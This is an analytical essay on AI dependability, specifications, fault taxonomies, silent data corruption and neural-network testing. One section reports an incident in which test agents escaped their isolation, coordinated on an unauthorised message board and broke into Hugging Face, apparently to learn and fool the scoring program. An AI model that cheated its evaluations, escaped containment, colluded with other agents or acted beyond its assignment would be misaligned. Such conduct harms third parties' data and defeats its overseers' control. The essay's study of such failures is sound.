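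This model is not trustworthy in the policy sense, which requires fairness regardless of what the bank wants. Engineers could also rule it out by adding fairness to the specification, but their reason for doing so would be ethical or legal. Mehrotra and colleagues similarly argue that reliable computation may be necessary in criminal justice but is not sufficient, because the legitimacy of the procedure matters as much as accuracy. For example, a court with an excellent predictor of reoffending could still owe the defendant reasons that he can challenge.

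The chatbot case comes from an interview with a developer of crew-planning software for airlines, who described the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but nobody can tell which ones are wrong. This is mainly a reliability problem. If each answer has a 0.8 probability of being right and mistakes are independent, the probability that five answers are all right is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Whether the chatbot is also unsafe depends on its use, such as whether people ask it about films or drug doses.

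The lack of warning matters as much as the error rate. A user who knows the rate can have the right amount of trust on average, but must still check all ten answers to find the two wrong ones. If another chatbot gave the same eight right answers but declined the other two questions, its user could rely on every answer it gave.

It is harder to say whether the first chatbot is misaligned. It may just lack the knowledge. But if its developers wanted it to admit uncertainty and its training rewarded confident guesses, the wrong answers are also an alignment failure. A user cannot tell from an answer which of these caused it.

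### The Hugging Face incident

The third case is a real incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software. The agents worked in isolated environments, without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. They got around the isolation, communicated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained credentials and some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

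Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Many of the agents on the board had unintentionally impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

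In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test and may not have considered this cheating. Drawing on later evidence, however, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Some agents joined the attack although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Others declined, and some of them called it unethical. The attack could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's scoring program did not include the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

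These findings have limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

OpenAI (2026) first called the event a "security incident". By August, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company had concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that the company had failed to act on several warnings.

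The attack was certainly a security failure. Hugging Face lost control of confidential data, and it makes little difference to the company that the intruders were not people. The 2004 taxonomy of faults fits less well, because it separates malice from accident. No person intended this attack, but it was not an accident like a hard disk crash.

There is also good evidence of misalignment. OpenAI identifies four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to gain rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. Training had reinforced some of the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to behave this way in the tests.

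Most AI researchers would call the incident a safety failure. It is doubtful that it was one in the engineering sense, because the harm was serious but probably not catastrophic.

Reliability is the least useful description of the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of them. Even an exact percentage would be a poor guide to the risk, because the failures were not independent, as agents that found the message board drew others into the attack.

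The chain of faults, errors and failures connects these descriptions. The tendency to cheat was probably a dormant fault from training, and the impossible tasks activated it. The AI component failed when agents went beyond their assignments. The isolation should have contained this failure, but it had security weaknesses, and OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it had by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

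People also missed earlier chances to intervene. One internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff investigated an alert on 27 June and advised that the test run did not have to stop. The incident was therefore an alignment failure in the component and a security failure in its containment. Together with the missed chances, these amounted to a system failure at OpenAI.

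### Legitimate purposes and unauthorised actions

The lending model example suggests that dependability can never replace alignment. Dependability is judged against correct service, which is what the people in charge intend the system to do. The definition doesn't require their intentions to be good. A program that writes convincing fraudulent emails, on time and without errors, is therefore dependable from the fraudster's point of view. Engineers could usually ignore this problem because they worked on telephones, brakes and aircraft, whose purposes few people dispute.

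The argument is right about dependability, though the safety attribute weakens it slightly. That attribute covers harm to a system's surroundings even when the owner does not mind, but only if the harm is catastrophic, and most fraud is not.

The example of the fraudster's program proves less about alignment, because the program pursues its user's goals and so is also aligned in the narrow sense. It is misaligned only in the wide sense, which requires someone to decide which goals are good for people in general. AI researchers have no more authority to decide this than engineers do.

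A defender of dependability can reply that unauthorised action is a failure under any sensible account of correct service. Bloomfield and Rushby define failure as a departure from behaviour that is explicitly specified or "implicitly expected", so breaking into other companies counts as a failure even if a test's instructions do not forbid it. The practitioners' definition gives the same result. If this is right, engineers can treat much of what AI researchers call misalignment as ordinary failure, and can contain an agent without first determining its goals.

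The reply works for the Hugging Face incident but not for the lending model, which does only what the bank has authorised. Calling something a failure also does not prevent it. Isolation and monitoring are familiar dependability methods, but OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, which is alignment work.

"Implicitly expected" also doesn't specify whose expectations count. Nearly everyone would agree that an agent shouldn't break into a system, but they might disagree about whether it may look up a published solution or leave a note for another agent. An agent with general access to a computer can do too many things for anyone to list all the forbidden ones in advance.

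## What counts as failure when no complete specification exists

Developers usually train a model because they cannot write down all the behaviour they want. It is then unclear what makes a particular output a failure, and whether dependability, which is defined in terms of failure, applies to trained models at all.

### The specification argument

The sceptical argument has four premises:

1. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service.
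2. A service can depart from correct service only if someone can state completely what correct service is.
3. Developers use learning for functions whose correct service nobody can state completely.
4. A system is dependable if its failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable.

If all four claims are true, neither "failure" nor "dependability" has a definite meaning for a learned function. The definitions of both terms come from Avizienis and colleagues, so the dispute is about whether correct service needs a complete statement and whether learned functions lack one.

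Kang and Shaw (2024) write in *tl;dr* that a generative model should produce outputs sufficiently similar to its training data, but that nobody can say precisely how similar is sufficient. They add that developers who could specify this would not need the model.

Rushby warned in 1988 that users may not notice failures in practice. Almost any diagnosis could look reasonable until someone performed an autopsy or took the engine apart. This observation shows that failures can be hard to detect, but the sceptical argument needs a stronger claim. A diagnosis that an autopsy refutes was a well-defined failure from the start, even if nobody had a specification for diagnosing the disease.

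### The world and the machine

"Correct service" can mean meeting a requirement or meeting a specification. The software engineer Michael Jackson separated the two by distinguishing the world from the machine. The machine is the computer and program that developers build, and the world is where people want it to have an effect. A requirement describes the desired effect in the world, and a specification describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world.

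*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. One requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The program receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. But it receives no signal when a visitor enters, and it cannot make anyone pay, so a programmer cannot implement the requirement as it stands.

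Two facts about the turnstile close the gap: a visitor must push the barrier before each entry, and nobody can push it while it is locked. The program can therefore count coins and pushes, and lock the barrier quickly whenever the two counts are equal. The reasoning has this form:

specification + facts about the world → requirement

If a boy climbs over the barrier, the program still meets its specification, but the requirement no longer holds because one of the assumed facts was false. Kang and Shaw give a real example from 1993, when Lufthansa Flight 2904 overran a runway, killing two and injuring 56. The software allowed reverse thrust only when the wheels were turning above a certain speed, because its designers assumed they always would be when the aircraft was on the ground. On the wet runway, the wheels aquaplaned and did not turn fast enough. Kang and Shaw also cite a National Academies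 study that attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs, and the rest to usability problems and poor understanding of requirements.

Even the turnstile has a requirement that is hard to state. The zoo wants everyone who has paid to be able to enter, but other people in the queue or a police cordon might stop them. Jackson and Zave therefore require only that the machine not prevent someone who has paid from entering.

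The requirement that a driverless car should not hit pedestrians is easy to state, but nobody can write a specification that decides, for every possible array of pixel values, whether it shows a pedestrian. Developers use labelled pictures instead. The premise that nobody can state correct service therefore holds for the classifier's specification but not for the car's most important requirement. If the car hits someone, it has clearly failed, and an investigator can usually establish whether a person was in front of the camera when the classifier's output was "road sign".

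The premise that no complete specification exists is stronger for language models, because even their requirements can be vague. For example, "Summarise this report well" is a requirement about the world because it concerns what a reader needs, but two readers may need different things.

### Fitness for purpose

In July 2026, Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University gave a keynote on this problem at FSE, a software engineering conference. The written version, *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), starts from Jackson's distinction and adds that a requirement is itself only a proxy for what people need. Developers then have to translate the requirement from the language of the world into that of the machine, which Shaw considers particularly hard because it requires understanding both.

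Her example, which she simplifies from one by Nancy Leveson, is a computer that controls a chemical reactor. In an emergency, the computer was required to leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The engineers meant process variables such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the term to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the valve that admits the catalyst. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened this valve. The program left the valve open, as its programmers intended, and the reactor overheated.

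Much of the knowledge that would prevent such mistakes is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down and the people who have it may not be aware of it. Shaw once visited a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. The room gave the company less control than expected, because experienced operators had been noticing problems from a new smell or a change in a sound as they walked around. Nobody had listed these signals as something the control room should report. A model trained on the plant's records would lack these signals too, since it can learn only from what people or instruments have recorded. Shaw calls these records the "digital shadows" of reality.

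She proposes that engineers ask whether a system is fit for its purpose instead of treating full correctness as the general goal. They need "sufficient correctness", which depends on the consequences of failure and on whether a person is likely to notice a problem and intervene. Engineers must decide for each project which properties matter and how confident they need to be in each.

Shaw would record these decisions in a "credential", a set of entries that each give a property, its value, the credibility of that value and its source. For a program's response time, one entry might be the requirement of at most 10 milliseconds in 90% of cases. Another might be a benchmark result of 8 ± 2 milliseconds with high credibility, and a third might be an observed 9 ± 5 milliseconds with low credibility. Engineers can add entries as they learn more, and the entries may disagree, so a credential can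 be useful even though it is never complete.

Fitness for purpose answers the sceptical argument only if someone fixes the purpose and the required level in advance. Otherwise a supplier can declare whatever it has built to be good enough. Rushby made the same point about expert systems. He wanted developers to agree on the standard of comparison before building, and to keep to it.

### Recognising failures without a complete specification

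The classical definition of failure does not require a complete specification, because it refers to what the system is intended to do. If a system meets its written specification but still fails, Avizienis and colleagues call the cause a specification fault, which might be an omission, an unwarranted assumption or a typing mistake. People may recognise such a failure only after it has happened, from its consequences. For example, a shopper can see that a robot has crushed a tomato without being able to define careful handling.

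A sceptic can reply that recognising a failure afterwards is too late for anyone building or buying the system. A buyer who cannot say beforehand what counts as failure cannot agree on a failure rate with the supplier, and after an accident each can claim to have intended something different. This is a serious practical problem, but it does not show that dependability is poorly defined, because many well-defined things are also hard to agree on and measure.

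Kang and Shaw point out that many conventional systems also lack precise specifications, especially those that depend on people and organisations, and that engineers judge these by their fitness for purpose. If failure were undefined without a complete specification, hospital booking software could not fail either. Trained models still differ from conventional programs in degree, because they have no human-written rules that determine each output and that a reviewer could read and object to. More of their mistakes are therefore likely to be found only in use.

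Some functions suited to AI have a complete specification. Rushby's example is finding faults in an electrical circuit. A simple program could simulate every combination of faults until one produced the observed symptoms, but this would take too long, so developers want a faster AI program. To test it, they can put known faults into a simulated circuit, give the program the resulting symptoms and compare its diagnosis with the faults they chose. Rushby had rule-based programs in mind, but the test would work equally well for a trained model.

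For other functions, developers can specify a failure rate without specifying each answer. A hospital might require a program to recommend the right treatment in a certain share of cases, although nobody can list the right treatment for every possible patient. The hospital then needs a test oracle, which is a way to judge a sample of the answers. Rushby describes comparing them with either the objectively correct answer, which may be unobtainable without surgery, or the opinion of experts who have the same information as the program.

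Researchers used expert opinion to evaluate MYCIN, an expert system that recommended treatments for infections. They mixed its recommendations with those of nine people, from students to faculty members, and asked a panel of experts to judge them all without knowing which came from the program. The panel considered MYCIN correct in 65% of cases, and none of the nine people scored above 62.5%. Without this comparison, MYCIN's score would look poor. Rushby adds that if experts in a field agree with one another only 70% of the time, it makes no sense to require a program to agree with any one of them 90% of the time.

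A failure rate based on a panel's judgments depends on who the judges are, and a stricter panel would have found more failures. The rate can still be a sound basis for relying on a system if the people who depend on the system accept the panel's standard. But it counts all mistakes equally, even though prescribing a fatal dose is far worse than prescribing a slightly inferior drug.

### Minimum and desired requirements

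Rushby's solution was to separate service requirements, such as input format and processing speed, from competency requirements, which concern knowledge or skill. Developers can specify the service requirements of an AI system as precisely as those of any other program. He then divided the competency requirements into a desired level of performance and a minimum acceptable level.

His example is a program that planned how to load army equipment, including tanks and helicopters, onto transport aircraft. The best plan is hard to define, and it is even harder to tell whether a given plan is the best. At a minimum, though, the aircraft had to stay balanced, within fixed limits, at every stage of unloading. Some of the equipment would leave by parachute during the flight, and moving a tank towards the door shifts the centre of gravity. A separate conventional program can check whether a plan meets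 this requirement by calculating the centre of gravity at each stage.

A partial specification is often enough for safety, because safety concerns a limited set of outcomes that must not happen. Engineers can rule out a crash caused by bad loading without knowing the ideal loading plan.

This works well for loading because the check uses weights and positions, which people can measure. It is much harder when the minimum requirement contains the concept that nobody could specify. "Do not hit a pedestrian" is a clear minimum for a driverless car, but a program that enforces it has to recognise pedestrians. A radar that detects any obstacle avoids part of this problem, but engineers then have to decide what counts as an obstacle, because a car that brakes for every plastic bag endangers the traffic behind it.

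The loading program also helps to assess Shaw's claim about the limits of assurance. She argues that generative AI's statistical foundation limits engineers to probabilistic statements about its results, and that such statements are not enough for safety engineering. She cites Philip Koopman, who argues that machine learning breaks the V-model. In this standard procedure, engineers divide system requirements into detailed ones, then rigorously check each level as they put the parts together.

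Her claim is plausible for a large model on its own, but not for every property of a system that contains one. Suppose a trained model proposes the loading plans and a conventional program rejects every plan that would unbalance the aircraft. Engineers can verify the checking program by ordinary methods, so their confidence that no unbalanced plan gets through does not depend on how the model works. But they can make only statistical claims about how good the accepted plans are, or how often the model will produce an acceptable one.

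Shaw acknowledges that software engineers are used to uncertainty but considers the statistical basis of language models different in kind. One reason to agree is that a model's failure probability depends on its inputs. An engineer who knows how a valve wears out can estimate its failure rate from its age and load. No comparable theory predicts how often a language model will give wrong answers to a new group of users, so any estimate is only as good as the sample of questions it is based on.

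### Harm without a malfunction

A car can cause harm even when every part works as its designers intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is an international standard for such hazards, which arise from "functional insufficiencies". The insufficiency may lie in the specification of what the vehicle should do, or in electrical and electronic parts that are inadequately specified or do not perform well enough.

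BSI, the British standards body, distinguishes these hazards from those caused by system failures, which fall under a separate series of standards, ISO 26262. The software company itemis gives the example of a camera that misses an obstacle when the sun is low. The camera has no broken part and the program has no bug, but the camera doesn't perform well enough in those conditions.

The pedestrian carrying a large board could be a similar case. Suppose all the labels were right, unlike in the earlier example, but the training data contained no picture of anyone carrying a board. The developers followed their procedure, and the classifier passed its tests. If it then mistakes the pedestrian for a road sign, the cause is a functional insufficiency.

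The standard and the classical taxonomy use different words for this. In its example, itemis calls the system "fault-free". Avizienis and colleagues consider an inadequate specification a fault, and in their usage a car that hits someone has failed whatever its specification requires. Their usage is clearer for an investigation, because under the standard's usage a car maker could say that nothing had failed. The distinction in the standards still helps designers, because looking for broken parts will not reveal that a camera is inadequate in low sun.

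The standard's forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), also covered reasonably foreseeable misuse. One example might be a driver who falls asleep because the car seems to steer itself. A specification that assumes an attentive driver would then be inadequate, even if the manual tells drivers to stay awake.

ISO defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by insufficiencies in the intended functionality or its implementation. Applying this definition does not require a complete specification, but someone must decide how much risk is reasonable.

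### A shopping robot and a chatbot

For their 2020 workshop, Wolter and Leucker described a household robot that should handle a tomato carefully in every setting, including new ones. Its developers cannot completely specify this behavior, but they can write a minimum requirement, a desired requirement and a rate. The table gives examples of each for the robot and for a shop's customer-service chatbot.

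| | Shopping robot | Customer-service chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirement | The gripper never squeezes anything hard enough to bruise a ripe tomato, and the arm stops when it touches a person | The chatbot never opens another customer's account, and never pays out more than £50 without an employee's approval |
| Desired requirement | The robot recognises tomatoes and handles them as a careful adult would | The chatbot solves problems as well as an experienced employee |
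| Rate | In homes that supplied no training data, a majority of three observers judge at least 99% of attempts correct | In a random sample of conversations each month, reviewers judge at most 1% of answers wrong |

The robot can meet its minimum requirement without recognising tomatoes. Engineers can find the bruising force by squeezing some ripe tomatoes, and a conventional controller with a force sensor can enforce that limit on every object. But the robot then cannot open most jars. If its designers allow more force for jars, the robot must first distinguish a jar from a tomato, so meeting the minimum requirement depends on the trained model again. The requirement also does not cover dropping the tomato or leaving it on a hot stove.

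The desired requirement depends on the observers' idea of a careful adult, but careful adults differ on whether to keep tomatoes in the fridge. An owner may also be saving one tomato for its seeds and not think to mention it. Observers who do not know the owner's reasons may approve of something the robot did that annoys the owner. Shaw makes a similar point about sunflowers, which may matter to a client as a source of oil, the national symbol of Ukraine or a subject of Van Gogh's paintings.

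The rate defines "new settings" as homes that supplied no training data, but it does not fix the mix of situations within those homes. Suppose observers watch 900 attempts in kitchens, where the robot fails 1% of the time, and 100 in gardens, where it fails 20% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 29 in 1,000, or 2.9%. An owner who uses the robot equally in both places would see a rate of 10.5%. Neither figure applies to a campsite, which Wolter and Leucker's "all situations" would include.

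The chatbot's actions are easier to limit than its words. Conventional software can block access to other accounts and refuse large payments, whatever the model outputs. A rule against promising refunds the shop does not owe would be much harder to enforce, because a program would have to recognise promises in ordinary language, and a sentence such as "We'll make sure you aren't out of pocket" might be one.

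The reviewers will also meet cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose a customer writes that her husband has died and asks the shop to close his account. The chatbot closes it correctly and wishes her a great day. One reviewer may pass this answer because the account is closed, and another may count it as a failure. The shop has to choose between these judgments and add its decision to the reviewers' instructions, so it will write part of the specification only after the chatbot is in service.

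## Faults in learned systems and how testing looks for them

When an AI system fails, engineers have to find the fault before they can repair it. In a conventional program, they can often trace a wrong output to a line of code. A trained model's output also depends on its data, the training settings developers chose, the framework (the library of code that runs the training) and the chips that do the arithmetic. Faults in any of these can lead to the same wrong answer, and many produce no error message.

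### From data to hardware

AI systems sometimes fail for ordinary reasons. In *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and sorted the faults into six layers, from the service that users see down to the infrastructure. In the service layer, they list mismatched text encodings, wrong file paths, congested networks and outdated models. They also note that ChatGPT had 173 outages in 2023. This layer also includes faults specific to learning, such as data drift, which is another name for distribution shift, and concept drift, which is a change in the relation between inputs and right answers. Concept drift occurs, for example, when fraudsters learn to make payments that look like everyone else's.

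Developers also make mistakes while building a model. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) sorts these into 92 types under five headings: the model, its inputs, training, the use of graphics processors (GPUs), and calls to the deep learning framework. The team read 477 discussions on the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and 582 records of bugs and code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. Only 149 of these 1,059 items described a fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners supplied another 226 examples.

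The frequency of faults differed greatly between the written records and the interviews. The most common fault in the records was an array of numbers with the wrong shape, which came up 21 times there but only 5 times in the interviews. Too little training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the records, and wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews and once in the records. The likely reason is that a wrong shape often stops the program with an error message, which people online can help with, whereas nobody can diagnose a poor dataset from a short question. Counting faults only from public bug reports would therefore miss much of what troubles developers.

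A survey of 21 other developers supports this. Nearly all (95%) had met problems with training data. Of those, 61% called the problems critical and 78% said they took a lot of effort to find and fix. Nobody said that about wrong shapes. These samples are small and date from before large language models became common. A developer who adapts a ready-made model no longer chooses its layers, so the findings about model structure are probably more out of date than those about data.

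One interviewee had loaded images with the colour values in the wrong position in the array, and said of the program, "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did".

| Where the fault arises | Example | Usual sign |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Wrong labels, or too few examples of one class | Wrong answers on some inputs |
| Training | A badly chosen learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the parameters | Slow training or lower accuracy |
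| Model | Too many or too few layers | Lower accuracy |
| Framework | The framework writes a result to the wrong place in memory | A crash, or wrong numbers without one |
| Hardware | A GPU gets a multiplication wrong | Often none |

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, connects such causes to accidents by adapting the chain of Avizienis and colleagues. Limitations in the training data or the architecture leave the model with an insufficiency. Certain inputs, which he calls triggering conditions, uncover it, and the model's output is then wrong. A later step, such as a plausibility check, may still correct the output. A safety-related failure happens only if this step does not compensate well enough:

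cause → insufficiency → wrong output → failure

The pedestrian with a board is a triggering condition in this sense. Burton leaves faults in the software and hardware that execute the model to existing safety standards. This division makes sense for a finished model but works less well for training. If a chip miscalculates during training, the error can end up in the model's parameters, in which case a hardware fault has caused an insufficiency.

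### Whether a wrong weight is a fault

Most of a model's parameters are weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs and intermediate values. No individual weight has a correct value. If developers train the same model twice on the same data, starting from different random numbers, the two sets of weights will differ almost everywhere, yet both models may work equally well. So when a classifier mistakes a pedestrian for a road sign, developers cannot identify any single weight as wrong, even though different weights would have given the right answer.

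A weight can be wrong if something changes it after training. For example, a memory chip may flip one bit of a stored weight. The correct value is then the one before the flip, and an engineer can restore it from a backup.

People could still call the whole set of weights the fault, but that would not help anyone decide what to change. Developers usually name causes they can act on, and none of the 92 types of fault in Humbatova and colleagues' taxonomy is a wrong weight in a trained model. Even these causes can be hard to separate. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) applies the taxonomy to repairs of real faulty models. Some repairs count under several types of fault because they change several things at once, such as the final layer and the loss function (the formula that scores the model's mistakes during training).

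*Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* (Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius, 2019) concludes that "there is no simple definition of a bug" in a system that learns from examples. This is more convincing as a claim about locating bugs than about detecting them, because people can often recognise a failure without agreeing on its cause. "Insufficiency" is a useful word here because it describes what is wrong with a model without specifying where the fault is.

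### Silent data corruption

Hardware faults are easier to define because arithmetic has right answers. Silent data corruption occurs when a chip produces a wrong result and nothing reports an error. Computer memory usually contains extra bits that reveal when a stored value has changed, but they do not reveal that the chip calculated the value wrongly.

The best field data come from ByteDance, TikTok's owner. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored language model training at the company. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or roughly one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 led to a visible training failure.

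These faults are hard to reproduce. On one faulty GPU, the researchers ran the same small training program 50 times, and only one run went wrong. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another case at ByteDance, in which engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved state. The loss, the measure of the model's mistakes that training tries to reduce, jumped in six of the runs, at a different step each time. Engineers in this position tend to suspect their own code and can spend weeks looking for a bug that does not exist.

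Testing chips before use catches only some faults. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and found that standard stress tests missed over 60% of such devices. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared about a year later, apparently because of wear. Many faults also depend on the particular numbers a chip multiplies, so a general test may never trigger them.

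Lei and colleagues instead check calculations during training. One of their methods relies on a simple fact about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Let A and B be matrices, and let **1** be a column of ones, so that multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. Then

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

The right side takes much less computation than the left, which requires the full product AB. If the two sides differ by more than rounding error, the chip has probably made a mistake, and the system repeats the calculation to confirm it. Other checks compare calculations that training performs twice anyway. Together, the checks slowed training by 0.86%. They also caught a bug in the training framework that wrote data outside its proper place in memory.

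Zheng and colleagues say error correction rules out memory as a source of corruption in their cases, but Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in a GPU's memory that error correction had missed. Both groups studied one company's machines, so their rates may not apply elsewhere.

### Injecting faults on purpose

Real corruption is too rare and irregular for most experiments, so most researchers use fault injection. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) instead compares training on known faulty machines with training on healthy ones.

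Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, trained small language models on a GPU and fixed every source of randomness, so that two normal runs would give identical results. In one out of ten training steps, their tool flipped one bit of an input just before a chosen multiplication and restored it afterward, so that only the result was wrong. They compared the resulting model with one from a normal run, and any difference had to come from the injected faults.

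The effect depended heavily on which bit they flipped. They used bfloat16, which stores a number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent (a power of two) and seven for the digits. Flipping the sign or a digit made no noticeable difference to the final loss. Flipping some of the exponent bits increased the loss, and flipping higher ones produced values that are not numbers. Exponent flips can have these effects because, with the exponent bits numbered from 0 to 7, changing bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^*j*), which is a factor of 65,536 for bit 4.

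*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the most visible faults are not always the most harmful. The researchers injected faults into two language models with about 130 million parameters each. In 1% of training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers in one part of the model. They then measured how far the loss rose above that of a normal run, at its worst and at the end of training.

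Language models use numbers called queries and keys to calculate attention, the weight each word gets when the model processes another word. Faults in these numbers barely affected the loss when they occurred, but led to some of the largest differences at the end of training. Faults in most other parts of the calculation caused large jumps in the loss that later training mostly undid. An engineer who watches only for sudden jumps in the loss would therefore miss some of the most lasting damage.

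That result concerns the forward pass, in which the model calculates its output. In the backward pass, the training program calculates gradients, which determine how to adjust each parameter. Faults in the backward pass did similar damage wherever they occurred. Gradients are usually tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0, and flipping one makes the gradient far too large. Xia and colleagues reduce this risk by multiplying the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and dividing the gradients by 2¹⁵ before using them.

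For example, bfloat16 stores the exponent of a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ as 01101011. Multiplying the gradient by 2¹⁵ changes the exponent to 01111010, so the fourth bit from the left is now 1 instead of 0. Flipping that bit makes the gradient too small by a factor of 65,536, instead of too large by the same factor. This does little harm, because the gradient then contributes almost nothing to that step. But the first bit is still 0, so flipping it would remain disastrous.

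The full protection combines this scaling with a repeated calculation of queries and keys and a check on the size of other values. With it, two larger models finished training with a loss within 0.0007 of a normal run, despite faults that made unprotected training collapse. The protection slowed training by 1.65% on one model and 6.76% on the other.

These models are still small, and the faults were far more frequent than real ones. Xia and colleagues also assume that a fault is temporary, so that repeating a calculation reveals it. At ByteDance, every confirmed fault was a lasting defect in a particular GPU, which could produce the same error twice. But those GPUs often gave the right result when a calculation was repeated, so repetition should catch at least some of the errors.

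Fault injection also works in other layers. Yu and colleagues describe a tool that introduces missing values and typing errors into a model's input data, and researchers can similarly make a language-model agent's tools fail.

### Testing when nobody knows the right answer

In all these experiments, a normal run served as the test oracle. Someone testing a finished model usually has no such reference, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. To test a model that recognises pedestrians, for example, someone has to mark the pedestrians in each test picture, which is too expensive for a million new pictures.

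Metamorphic testing avoids part of the problem by checking whether two outputs fit together, without asking whether either is right. Suppose a detector D takes a photograph *x* and draws a box around each pedestrian. If the tester mirrors the photograph, the boxes should move to the mirrored positions:

D(mirror(*x*)) = mirror(D(*x*))

This equation is the metamorphic relation. If the detector draws a box spanning 200 to 260 pixels from the left edge of a photograph 1,000 pixels wide, it should draw one spanning 740 to 800 pixels in the mirrored photograph. If it doesn't, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. The original photograph may contain no pedestrian there, or the detector may have missed one in the mirrored picture. Either way, the tester has found a failure without labelling anything, and can repeat the test automatically on a million photographs.

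The method misses every mistake that the model makes consistently. A detector that overlooks the pedestrian with a board in both pictures passes the test. Testers also have to check that the relation is true for the program they are testing. Mirroring turns a "no left turn" sign into "no right turn", so the same relation would be wrong for a program that reads road signs. Darkening a photograph should not change the result as long as a person could still see the pedestrian.

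Testers also need to decide how large a difference matters, since a bounding box that is two pixels off is hardly a failure. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) uses a related test that does require labels. It compares a detector's accuracy on original and altered images, with a manually set threshold for bug severity.

Another partial oracle is disagreement between several models run on the same input. This finds mistakes that only one model makes but misses those they all share.

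### Neuron coverage

Testers also need to know when they have tested enough. For conventional programs, they often measure code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, because tests cannot reveal a bug in code they do not run.

Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because nearly every input runs through the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network, and it is active if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. For a set of tests,

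neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates ÷ all neurons

If a network has ten neurons, and one test activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 while another activates 3 and 4, the two tests together cover 40% of the neurons. The DeepXplore program searched for inputs that activated new neurons and also made several similar networks disagree, using their disagreement as the test oracle.

In an experiment with several networks, ten random inputs were enough for 100% code coverage but never gave more than 34% neuron coverage. This shows that neuron coverage is harder to satisfy. "DeepXplore" treats the result as evidence that neuron coverage is a much better measure, but the experiment could not show whether tests with higher coverage find more faults, which is what testers need to know.

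Neuron coverage may be less informative than code coverage. Running a line of code can reveal a fault because the line usually has a definite job, whereas a neuron contributes to many outputs together with thousands of others, so activating it once reveals little about what it does in other combinations. Researchers responded with finer measures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one that divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) also covers a version of MC/DC, a strict criterion from conventional software testing.

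The 2019 study reported a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) followed up an experiment by Yan and colleagues that compared two ways of generating tests. One looked for inputs that increased coverage, and the other used gradients to find the small changes to an input that would most increase the model's error. The gradient method found more defects, and retraining on its tests made the models more robust. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the gradient method was more effective.

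However, they found that retraining on the gradient method's tests did not repair the defects that the coverage method had found, even when they restricted the coverage method to the kinds of change that a gradient method could make. The two methods seem to find different defects, so searching for higher coverage may still be one useful source of tests, but a high coverage score is poor evidence that testing is complete.

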